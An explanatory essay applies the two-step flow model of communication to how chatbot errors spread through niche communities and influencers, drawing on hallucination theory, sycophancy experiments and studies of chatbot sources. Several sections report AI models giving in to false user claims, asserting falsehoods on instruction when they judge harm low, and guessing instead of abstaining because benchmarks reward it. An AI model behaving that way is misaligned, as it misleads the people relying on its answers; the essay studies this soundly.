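# Opinion leaders and the spread of AI-generated misinformation in niche communities

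## The two-step flow model and its terms

The two-step flow of communication is the hypothesis that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to people who follow the subject less closely. Sociologists proposed it in the 1940s after studying how voters in one Ohio county made up their minds. It can also describe how a false statement from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, spreads among people who trust one another.

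In an invented example, the moderator of a forum for freshwater shrimp keepers asks a chatbot whether a fish medicine is safe in a shrimp tank. The chatbot answers that it is, but the medicine contains copper, which kills shrimp. The moderator has given good advice for years and does not check the ingredients this time. She posts the recommendation in her own words, and several members who have not seen the chatbot's answer treat their tanks that evening.

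An opinion leader is someone whose views others in a community regularly seek or follow on a particular subject. The moderator is an opinion leader, and the members who receive claims from her are followers. The forum is a niche community, which is a group that gathers around one specialist interest or health condition and has its own experts and meeting places.

### The founding studies

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how people decide during a presidential campaign. They used a panel, interviewing the same 600 voters in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November. Three more groups of 600 each gave a single follow-up interview. *The People's Choice* (1944), their book on the study, reported that few voters changed their minds. To the researchers' surprise, those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. The researchers began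 to suspect that these influential acquaintances followed the campaign in the media more closely than the people they influenced. Elihu Katz, Lazarsfeld's student and later co-author, retold the story of the study in *His Master's Voice* (2022).

That was still a guess, based on whether respondents saw themselves as giving or taking advice. Later studies tried to interview both people in a conversation. In Decatur, Illinois, a team under Lazarsfeld interviewed between 700 and 800 women about food shopping, fashion, films and politics, asked for the names and addresses of the people they had talked to, and then looked for those people. Katz and Lazarsfeld published the results in 1955 as *Personal Influence*. Husbands influenced wives on politics, and young women influenced older women on fashion. The leaders also paid more attention to the media than the people they influenced did, which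 supports the first step of the two-step flow, from the media to opinion leaders.

Katz reviewed the existing research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". He also named three things that make a leader, which Harff, Stehr and Schmuck (2025), in *Revisiting opinion leadership in the digital realm*, list in his shorthand: the values a person represents ("who one is"), competence ("what one knows") and social position ("whom one knows"). The shrimp moderator has all three, since she stands for careful animal keeping, has years of experience, and knows most of the active members. But these are all facts about her, so a follower who relies on them has no separate evidence that this particular claim about the medicine is true.

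The doctors studied by Katz, James Coleman and Herbert Menzel resemble a niche community more closely than the people in the Ohio and Decatur studies do. The researchers tracked the spread of a new antibiotic through four Midwestern towns, searching pharmacy records for the date of each doctor's first prescription and asking the doctors to name their closest colleagues. Doctors usually first heard about the drug from the company's representative, then traded opinions with colleagues and used a journal article as confirmation. The moderator in the example heard the first news and made a recommendation without that confirmation.

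By the end of his career, Katz had listed several corrections to the original two-step model. Two steps were probably too few, people mostly took turns influencing and being influenced, influence tended to come from equals, and opinion leaders could lead resistance to a new idea as well as its adoption. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) cites some of the evidence for the first correction, from an earlier study of a fairly small population in which 90% of recommendation chains ran for more than one step and 38% involved at least four people.

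This research is good evidence that people influence one another's votes, purchases and prescriptions. There is less evidence for the step from media to leaders, where the main finding is that leaders consume more media. The researchers tracked choices and did not follow a false claim to see whether leaders noticed it was false.

### Why leadership is usually specific to a subject

The Decatur women who led on fashion were mostly not the ones who led on politics. Katz (2015), in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?*, describes a long debate over whether opinion leaders usually specialise in this way. The sociologist Robert Merton found in the 1940s that people with influence on local matters differed from those with influence on wider ones, and surveys keep finding different numbers of self-described leaders in different areas. But some studies find the same people leading in several areas.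 The evidence seems to favour specialisation, with some spillover between areas.

Katz and Lazarsfeld found that people had to be interested in a subject to talk about it, but that interest alone did not make anyone a leader. Young women led on fashion because their friends were interested in it too, which gave them people to lead.

In a niche community that pool is small, and everyone in it shares a hobby or an illness. The shrimp forum probably has no toxicologist who could spot the copper problem at once. The spillover matters as well, because the moderator knows about breeding and water quality, and a question about medicines lies just outside that knowledge. This is a plausible reason for her to ask a chatbot, and her followers may not notice where her competence stops. If leaders do turn to chatbots for this reason, they will tend to consult a model on the questions whose answers they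 are least able to check. This is an inference from the older studies, which were not designed to test it.

Scholars have long disagreed about what leaders do with the material they receive. The sociologist Todd Gitlin argued in 1978 that if leaders merely pass on media content, the idea of opinion leadership disguises the power of the media. Later theorists answered that a leader can act as a critic who protects the group from bad information. Katz notes that these later ideas are mostly untested. The difference matters in practice for model errors, because a leader who filters material will stop some of them instead of passing them on with her endorsement.

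### Model errors, deception and synthetic personas

A model error is a false or misleading statement that a language model produces without anyone intending to deceive. The chatbot's answer about the fish medicine is an example. *Scaling the Idea of Opinion Leadership to Address Health Misinformation* (Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks, 2024) lists factual errors, fabricated sources and dangerous advice as the main types in health.

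Deliberate deception starts with the person using the model. A supplement seller who tells a model to write fake testimonials already knows they are false, and the model only saves time writing them. A more accurate model would have helped the moderator, but it would do little to stop a seller who doesn't want accuracy.

The broader term AI-generated misinformation covers both cases because it means false content that an AI system produced, whether or not the person who posts it knows it is false. However, Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks adopt a definition that limits misinformation to what spreads unintentionally, which would exclude the seller. The moderator's post is hard to classify under any definition, because the claim came from a model but she worded it herself.

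A synthetic persona is an account with an AI-generated face, voice or claimed expertise. The speaker is artificial, but the posts may be true or false. Harff and colleagues argue that openly artificial virtual influencers such as Lil Miquela can count as opinion leaders, since followers form attachments to them. An invented doctor with an invented medical degree is different because followers rely on competence that does not exist. There may also be no experienced person between the model and the followers to catch mistakes.

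A few more terms name things that happen at particular points between the model and the followers.

| Term | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A model's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want | The model's answer to the leader |
| Abstention | A model's declining to answer because it does not know | The model's answer to the leader |
| Cascade | The chain of adoptions or reshares that follows from one starting post | Spread among followers |
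| Resharing number (R) | The average number of further exposures that each exposure causes through resharing | Spread among followers |
| Provenance label | A notice that someone made or altered content with AI, whether or not the content is true | The post on the platform |
| Correction note | A notice on a post that disputes its accuracy or adds missing context | The post on the platform |

### Are influencers opinion leaders?

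The opinion leaders in the Ohio and Decatur studies were friends, relatives and neighbours. Watts and Dodds, whose simulations question how much such people matter to large-scale spread, insist that opinion leaders in the original sense do not head organisations and are not media personalities. They write that Oprah Winfrey may well sway the public, but they treat that as a question about media influence. PolCommTech's podcast page *The Two-Step Flow and Opinion Leaders with Nick Switalski* reports a similar distinction from a study of Twitter by Dubois and Gaffney, who separate popular accounts from locally influential people and find the second group closer to what Katz and Lazarsfeld had in mind.

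By that standard, the forum moderator is a better fit than a nutrition influencer with a million followers, because she talks with the members and they can answer her. The fit is imperfect because a moderator can usually delete posts and ban people, while the leaders of the 1940s had no such formal power over their neighbours.

Amelia Burke-Garcia, a health communication researcher, argues the opposite. She and Soskin Hicks describe influencers as the opinion leaders of the digital age, who come from the communities they influence and have earned trust there. The successful ones, they write, keep a sense of intimacy with thousands or even millions of people. A 2025 commentary by Murphy-Reuter and Burke-Garcia for the National Academy of Medicine adds that health agencies push messages out, while followers go to an influencer when they want something, and that these visits build trust over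 the years. Both texts rely on earlier research and do not directly compare influencers with acquaintances. Both also recommend AI tools for health communication, a field in which Burke-Garcia runs an initiative and Murphy-Reuter's nonprofit is developing a model.

Harff and colleagues place influencers between traditional opinion leaders and celebrities. They classify leaders by how they built their audience and how personally they communicate. Friends and active members of small online groups are leaders in the traditional sense. Celebrities such as athletes and television presenters are distant and owe much of their audience to the media industry. Influencers built a large audience themselves, talk about their private lives and respond to followers, though mostly to the group as a whole. In this scheme, an audience of around 10,000 followers is large and scattered enough to count as public.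 For a smaller audience, the classification depends on whether the person knows or talks with most of its members. Harff and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions come mainly from qualitative work, and that the idea that influencers persuade better than celebrities still needs testing.

Dubois and Dommett (2025), in *Reconceptualising political influencers*, find many competing definitions for political influencers alone and prefer to think in terms of a spectrum. A workable compromise is to define an influencer as an opinion leader who addresses a large online audience, often for income, although most of the classic evidence is about people with much smaller circles. Harff and colleagues point out that an influencer's audience may include traditional opinion leaders, who pass information on to their own contacts. A chatbot's error could therefore reach a famous aquarium channel first,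 then the shrimp moderator, and then her forum.

### The model in the place of the mass medium

Applying the two-step flow to AI means replacing radio and newspapers with a language model. The substitution partly works, since the language model supplies the content, the opinion leader picks up some of it, and followers get the leader's version.

Katz liked to quote the French social psychologist Gabriel Tarde, who wrote of newspapers in 1898 that "one pen suffices to set off a million tongues". Those people were all discussing the same printed page. If the paper had a fact wrong, a reader could look at what the opinion leader had read, a rival could dispute it and the editor could print a correction. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each person who asks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million conversations with AI systems from 2023 to 2025 and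 describes most such exchanges as one-to-one, with no audience. Others therefore have no shared text to check. When the moderator rewrites the answer as her own advice, they can't even tell that a chatbot was involved.

People can choose to share their chatbot conversations, and one of Zu's three datasets consists of about 129,000 that users had made public through links. Social media can also make the source more visible. In the "reaction" videos that Harff and colleagues discuss, followers watch the original message and the leader's response together. A moderator could do something similar by posting her question with the chatbot's full answer, and someone might then ask about the copper. Zu's evidence covers what people write to chatbots, and is detailed only for political subjects. The analysis left out the chatbots' replies, so it cannot show how often they were wrong.

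### The one-step objection

If followers can ask a chatbot themselves, the opinion leader may not matter much. Bennett and Manheim (2006) made a version of this argument well before chatbots, in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*. They saw American public communication moving towards messages that campaigns and advertisers aim directly at individuals. They argued that opinion leaders would "lead" less, because they were more likely to reinforce existing opinions than to change how people saw an issue. Katz disagreed, because he expected people to need more specialised interpreters as information grew more complex.

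Chatbots make the objection stronger. According to Zu, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had roughly 700 million weekly users in July 2025, who sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. More than 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. The user count is over a year old, and use has grown since. Many shrimp keepers must be among those users. Burke-Garcia and Soskin Hicks suggest that a purpose-built health AI could itself become "the newest form of opinion leader". The model would then take over the moderator's role as well as the newspaper's.

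The direct route is real, but it differs from the one-step flow Bennett and Manheim described. Their flow begins when a sender selects a target, whereas a chatbot user has to think of the question. A member who has never heard of the medicine will not ask about it until the moderator brings it up. The doctors in the antibiotic study used several sources for one decision, and forum members can do the same by hearing of a treatment from the moderator and then asking a chatbot about it. Usage totals don't show how often that happens, because they don't record what prompted the question or what the person did with the answer.

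The two routes together could be worse than either alone. A member who doubts the moderator's post and asks the chatbot the moderator used may well get the same wrong answer, which then looks like a second opinion.

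## Why language models make errors on specialist subjects

The shrimp moderator's chatbot might have given a wrong answer because the medicine hardly appeared in its training data. She might also have worded her question so that it invited a yes, or the chatbot might have searched the web and found a seller's page. These causes can combine. Research on them covers only the first step in the spread of misinformation, from the model to the person asking. It gives some idea of how often wrong answers appear, but not how many a leader would notice or go on to post.

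### Facts that appear rarely in the training data

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for the birthday of the OpenAI computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example and argues mathematically that such errors follow from how developers train and test models.

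Language models are first pretrained, which means they learn to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. A model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. It still learns that a sentence about a birthday ends in a date, because people write such sentences when they have a date to give. A good imitation will therefore include a date, even if the right one was never in the training data.

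Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that the base model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. If a fact follows no pattern and never appeared in training, the classifier can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that rate gives about 100%, so almost everything the model writes about that fact will be false.

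The next step uses a method from Alan Turing to estimate how often a model meets a fact it has never seen. Suppose the training text contains ten statements about the dose of a shrimp medicine. Six are about one popular product, two are about another, and two more products get one statement each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about products that appear only once, here 2 in 10, or 20%. Turing's method estimates that the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about a product that has not yet appeared. When many products appear only once, there are probably many others that happened not to appear.

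For patternless facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model's probabilities were all too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its training score.

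With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated base model would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. The bound is lower than the singleton rate because of two corrections, which subtract about half a percentage point because everyone has 364 wrong birthdays and about one and a half points for sample size. With only a million statements, the sample-size correction grows and the bound falls below 8%. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for a hobby with a small literature, although its reasoning still applies. A hobby's singleton rate is probably high, since many of its facts appear in a single forum post or on one product label.

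The bound is also uninformative for questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a medicine is safe, because a blind guess is right half the time. It is more informative for doses, dates, names and references. It assumes that nothing else in the data helps with the answer. A model might work out from general chemistry that copper harms shrimp, but not which brands contain copper. Finally, the bound applies only to base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid these errors altogether by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

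Models sometimes find a pattern where there isn't one. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models inferred what an invented drug does from the form of its name. The same error could easily happen with aquarium products or supplements, whose names often suggest a purpose but don't state the ingredients.

Foragers face a harder version of the problem. More than 5,000 species of fleshy mushroom grow in North America, and most have never been tested for toxicity, according to *Mushrooming Risk*, a report by the US consumer group Public Citizen. About 15 are known to be deadly and another 60 toxic. For most of the rest, the correct answer to "can I eat this?" is that nobody knows, and more training text would not change that.

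### Why a model answers instead of abstaining

After pretraining, developers train the base model further to make it a useful assistant and often to reduce false statements. This stage, called post-training, could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the benchmarks developers use to compare models discourage abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives it partial credit at best.

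The usual scores have the same effect as a school exam with no penalty for wrong answers. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence. A developer who selects models by the usual scores will tend to choose one that guesses. The proof for base models doesn't establish how strongly any particular developer responds to this incentive.

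Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for abstaining. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark is now one of nine tests in its main index. With a one-point penalty, guessing still raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may be reasonable for a general test, but a shrimp keeper would want much better odds before putting medicine in a tank.

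### Questions that already contain the answer

A nutrition influencer who distrusts a food additive may ask a chatbot for a one-minute video script explaining why the additive is toxic, rather than asking whether it is. If the model complies, it can produce a false statement even on a subject that its training data covered well.

*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that sycophancy is common in assistants trained on human preferences. This is probably because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training rewards agreement.

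Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) report the largest of the recent medical experiments in *Why LLMs Give In*. They took 500 questions and answers from a collection based on websites of the US National Institutes of Health. For each one, a model wrote a plausible false claim and a physician checked it. They then tested the claims on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In half the trials, the user's first question included the claim, and in the other half, the user raised it as an objection after the model had answered. They counted only conversations in which the first answer was correct.

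The user claimed to be a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, for example by writing "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that..." Some users cited a fake journal article or fake guidelines. In half the trials, the model's instructions included the verified answer. With ten repetitions of every combination, the experiment had 1.2 million trials.

| Model | Gave in when the claim was in the first question | Gave in when the claim came as an objection |
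|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81% | 0.41% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.15% | 2.69% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.37% | 8.64% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84% | 9.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.50% | 14.12% |
| All five | 2.53% | 6.99% |

These rates are fairly low. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the lowest rate for objections, also graded all the answers, so the grading may have favoured it. However, its grades agreed closely with those of two human raters, one a physician, on a sample of 480 trials. It's unclear whether objections are always the more dangerous form. Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, an earlier test using the same collection of questions, found more sycophancy when the false claim came at the start.

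The models gave in 9.01% of the time when the objecting user claimed to be a physician, compared with 5.05% for a layperson. DeepSeek's model gave in to claimed physicians about one time in five. This is worrying for the two-step flow because opinion leaders often have some expertise and may mention it when they ask. The experiment did not test informal standing, such as ten years spent moderating a forum, so whether it has the same effect is an open question.

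Citing several fake sources in a first question raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08%, but citing them in an objection to the model's answer lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67%. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the evidence when they had already given an answer. A model may therefore scrutinize a dubious article less if an influencer pastes it into her first message than if she brings it up later.

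Putting the verified answer in the instructions reduced the rate for objections only from 7.80% to 6.30%, although it reduced the rate for first questions from 3.73% to 1.34%. Rates also varied more from question to question than from model to model, so an average of 2.53% can hide a few questions on which models give in often, and a community might care a great deal about one of those. All 500 questions came from subjects that a national health agency has written about. Models could well give in more often on rare facts, about which they have learned less.

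The influencer's request for a script differs from these prompts because it gives the model a task, and the model has to refuse or argue to stay accurate. Experiments closer to that situation have found much higher rates. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) ran 75 encounters per model in which simulated emergency patients pressed for care that the model should have refused. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in every time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick in 88% of encounters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%. These were among the most compliant models tested, and stronger models were available when the results appeared in January.

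*The Patient Is Always Right?* describes another test, in which researchers altered evidence from clinical trials. They replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, a therapy for another illness, an object with no medical use or a poison, and models went along with every kind of swap. Up to 80% of the answers about a poison gave no sign that anything was wrong. The false premise was in the material itself, and the user did not push the models to accept it.

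Newer models are better in some respects, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something false if it judges the harm to be low. Those instructions came from the system prompt, the text a developer sets before the conversation begins, so they aren't quite the same as the influencer's request. But a model could plausibly judge the harm from a short script on a food additive to be low.

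### Community posts and sales pages as sources

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. This should help with rare facts, because the model no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. But the answer then depends on whoever has written about the subject online, and in a niche community that may be only a few enthusiasts and the people who sell to them.

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports a study of this problem, published in November. Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences, and colleagues asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells and autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" They ran 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto and received 5,025 links, or about nine per answer.

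Of those links, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, or about two per answer. Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%. The share of links to businesses selling treatments ranged from 53% for Meta's Llama to 0.8% for Grok, with Gemini at 28%, ChatGPT at 24%, DeepSeek at 8% and Claude at 4%.

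The study counted links, so it doesn't show what share of the answers were false. A chatbot could cite a clinic's page and still warn that the treatment is unproven. Snyder worries that chatbots present information "as a sort of ground truth with a little link" to a source that looks reputable. Many of the businesses made unsupported claims about treating the three conditions.

Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells and that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics created pages about stem cells only to appear in related search results. If so, a technique for attracting human searchers also works on chatbots, and a supplement seller or an aquarium shop could use it too.

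Influencers' own material can enter by the same route. Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the ordinary search results. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking counted the sources they cite for health queries, and its *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* reports that YouTube was the most cited site, with 20,621 of 465,823 citations (4.43%). The overviews appeared on more than 82% of the health searches, according to Search Engine Journal. The second most cited site was ndr.de, run by a German public broadcaster, which suggests that many of the searches were German. The count shows that a video can serve as a source for a health answer as readily as a written page, but 4.43% is not the share that goes to influencers, because hospitals and medical schools also post on YouTube.

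Forum posts also contribute to errors. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026), a press release about an audit of five chatbots, says that the chatbots draw on data that includes question-and-answer forums and social media. The scientific content in that data is mostly limited to openly available articles, which make up only 30–50% of published studies.

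This can create a loop. The shrimp moderator posts that the medicine is safe, and a few weeks later a keeper on another forum asks a different chatbot about it. The chatbot's search finds her post, because hardly anyone else has written about that product and shrimp. The chatbot repeats her claim and links to her post. Using a different chatbot therefore doesn't protect the keeper, because its answer comes from the same mistake.

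A similar loop can run through training. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom err on facts that appear often in the data, but also reproduce errors found there. A model may therefore learn a false claim that a community repeats hundreds of times as firmly as a true one. The theory of rare facts doesn't capture this kind of error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala counts anything in the source documents as a fact. By that standard, a model that repeats a popular myth from a forum has made no error.

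There is good evidence that chatbots cite sellers and that AI answers cite YouTube. The complete loop, from a leader's post to an AI answer and back to the community, is an inference from those findings, because none of these studies followed a single claim through every step.

### Error rates in late 2026

Models have become much more accurate in the past year. The AA-Omniscience benchmark is one of the better measures of this because it counts abstentions separately from errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. In late 2025 The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of them right and had led the benchmark until Gemini 3 Pro came out. Some other models were more accurate but lost points by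 guessing.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. The firm publishes accuracy, net scores and the share of responses that were wrong among all those that weren't correct. Readers can use these figures to estimate how a model's responses to 100 questions would break down.

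| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025 version) | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026 version) | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026 version) | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

From the older Claude model to Fable 5.1, correct answers nearly doubled, while wrong answers fell by less than a third. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger. But when Fable 5.1 doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 69% of the time, compared with 48% for the older model (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The harder questions may explain some of that increase. In Anthropic's own tests on factual questions without web access, Mythos 5.1 also abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct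 and more incorrect answers. Anthropic also reported that another of its models, Opus 5, confidently stated answers it was unsure of in "a surprising number of cases".

Gemini 4 Carbon has broad knowledge but still abstains from some questions. It might be the safer choice for the moderator, even though it answers fewer questions, because "I don't know" would at least prompt her to check the label on the bottle.

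It is not known whether language models have improved as much on specialist subjects as on general ones. Artificial Analysis chose its topics for their economic relevance, so they probably don't include shrimp keeping. Its comparison by domain scores each model relative to the others in that domain, so it doesn't show whether models have improved as much on health as on law. In late 2025 the best model varied by domain, with Grok 4 leading in health, so a high overall score didn't guarantee the best answers on a particular subject.

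The closest test of rare facts uses questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the researchers collected them. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of wrong answers, 12.1%. This is encouraging, but a subject with its own Wikipedia article is still better documented than most aquarium medicines. Models working from memory have probably improved more slowly on hobby questions than the headline scores suggest. Progress may have been faster with web search, provided that someone reliable has written about the subject online.

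Some evidence on health is broken down by subject, but it is older. The audit that BMJ Group publicised appeared in April 2026 and tested models from 2025 (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok) on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time* reports that 30% of responses were "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic". Epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, puts the number of responses at 250 and identifies nutrition, stem cell therapies and performance supplements as high-risk areas. All three have plenty of influencers and sellers, which fits the explanation that chatbots learn from what those people write, though the audit didn't test that explanation.

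Current chatbots do better than earlier ones. According to the technology news site Dataconomy, OpenAI reported in 2026 that the rate of ChatGPT health answers flagged for factual problems had fallen by 71% in two months. The figure comes from monitoring real conversations, but it is a relative change for all health topics and doesn't separate common conditions from obscure ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes markedly fewer false statements and is markedly less sycophantic than the previous version.

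The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth (2026) asked four chatbots a question that had preceded a case of bromide poisoning. None suggested replacing table salt with bromide, but Illingworth found omissions in their answers. This was one person's informal test, so it is weak evidence of how common omissions are. Still, an answer that omitted copper would mislead the shrimp moderator even if every sentence in it were true.

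## What influencers do with AI output before posting it

A wrong answer in a chat window misleads at most one person unless that person posts it to a community. The posted claim may look quite different from the original answer.

Suppose a nutrition influencer asks a chatbot about a herbal extract. The chatbot answers that the extract may lower blood sugar slightly, that the trials were small, and that anyone taking diabetes medicine should ask a doctor first. It links to a review article and gives a daily dose of 1,500 milligrams. That dose is wrong because it is for the dried herb, and the extract is several times stronger. In a forty-second video that evening, the influencer says the extract balanced her blood sugar, gives the dose as 1,500 milligrams a day, and offers her followers a discount code.

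In this invented case, the influencer's post kept the wrong dose but left out the small trials, the warning, the link and any mention of the chatbot. Evidence about this step between the model and the followers is mostly indirect. Researchers have asked creators about their habits, simulated the rewriting and graded finished posts, but none of the studies below compares a chatbot's answer with the post an influencer made from it.

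### How many creators use AI

A company surveyed 3,000 professional creators in spring 2026, and 94% said they used AI tools. That figure may include people who only use AI to clean up sound or write captions, so the 44% who used it for ideas or scripts is more relevant. That 44% combines two uses with different risks. A creator who asks for ten video ideas about fibre still has to find the facts, while one who asks for a finished script gets the facts from the AI too. Companies that survey creators often sell them software or services, which gives the companies a reason to make AI use look normal. Independent figures are hard to find, and a survey of professionals leaves out volunteers such as the shrimp moderator.

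*Behind the Screens* (2024), a UNESCO survey of 500 creators in 45 countries, found that 62% did not systematically verify information before sharing it. About four in ten judged a source's credibility mainly by measures of popularity, such as likes and views.

That survey is two years old and covered information of all kinds, so it is only a rough guide to how creators treat chatbot answers now. A chatbot's answer has no likes or views, so a creator who usually judges information by those would need another way to judge it, and might well go by how confident and well written it is.

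### Asking and selecting

The influencer could have prevented the error by asking which form of the herb the trials used, because the chatbot might then have distinguished the dried herb from the extract. A sycophantic model asked for a script about the extract's benefits may simply write one.

Once the influencer has the AI's answer, she can check it more easily than her followers, who see only what she keeps in the video. She has the link, the warning and the exact wording, and probably a bottle of the extract with a lower dose on its label.

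Influencers seem to keep the benefits in what they post and often leave out the harms. The University of Sydney (2025) reported on a study of 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about medical tests, in which 87% of posts mentioned benefits and 15% mentioned possible harms. Only 6% mentioned the risk of overdiagnosis or overtreatment, and 6% mentioned scientific evidence, while 34% used personal anecdotes to promote the test.

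The posts may have had nothing to do with AI, and some of their creators may never have read about the harms. But if creators treat chatbot answers the same way, they will leave out most of the warnings when they post. An accurate answer can then become a misleading post, and a model that adds more warnings won't help much if influencers cut them.

### Rewriting by simulated personas

Rewriting can lose facts even when nobody means to remove them. Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, using language models in place of people. They wrote 21 prompts that each told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to play a persona such as a medical expert, a young parent or a lifestyle influencer. They also collected ten short news articles on crime, education, healthcare, marketing, politics, sport and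 technology.

In the first part of the experiment, a persona rewrote an article, another copy of the same persona rewrote the result, and so on for 30 rewrites. A separate program, the auditor, wrote ten factual questions about each original article. After each rewrite, it checked how many a reader could still answer correctly from the text.

The misinformation index is the number of questions that a reader could no longer answer correctly, so it runs from 0 to 10. The misinformation propagation rate is the average index over the whole chain:

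propagation rate = (index after rewrite 1 + index after rewrite 2 + … + index after rewrite 30) / 30

If a chain of 30 rewrites loses one fact at the first rewrite and seven more at the seventh, its index is 1 for the first six rewrites and 8 for the other 24. Its propagation rate is therefore (6 × 1 + 24 × 8) / 30 = 6.6. Maurya and colleagues call a rate of up to 1 a "factual error", a rate above 1 and up to 3 a "lie", and anything higher "propaganda".

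These names are misleading, because the auditor scores a missing fact the same as a false one. An accurate summary that left out four of the ten details would count as propaganda. The index also gives every fact equal weight, although losing the warning about diabetes medicine matters far more than losing the number of people in a trial.

Of the 210 combinations of persona and article, 47 fell in the range for factual errors, 97 in the range for lies and 66 in the range for propaganda. The table groups the personas by their average rate over the ten articles, with the highest first in each group.

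| Average propagation rate | Personas |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Young parent, conservative religious leader, lifestyle influencer, environmentalist, left-wing individual, gadget enthusiast, rural educator, right-wing individual |
| 2 to 3 | Sensationalist news agency, startup founder, peacekeeper, conflict creator, brand collaborator |
| Below 2 | Opinion columnist, LGBTQ+ advocate, person with little education, simplifier, medical expert, investigative journalist, technology expert, neutral news agency |

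Maurya and colleagues conclude that personas with a strong identity or ideology distort facts, while expert personas preserve them. The lifestyle influencer fits this pattern. It was prompted to aim for viral potential, add a personal touch and mention fashionable products, and it had the third-highest average.

Other results fit less well. The brand collaborator was prompted to promote products and include discount codes, yet it preserved more facts than the lifestyle influencer. So did the conflict creator, whose purpose was to provoke disputes. The young parent, which had the highest average at 5.48, was told to remove or play down anything unsuitable for children. That would be hard to do with a crime report without cutting the murder statistics, so the rates probably reflect omission at least as much as invention.

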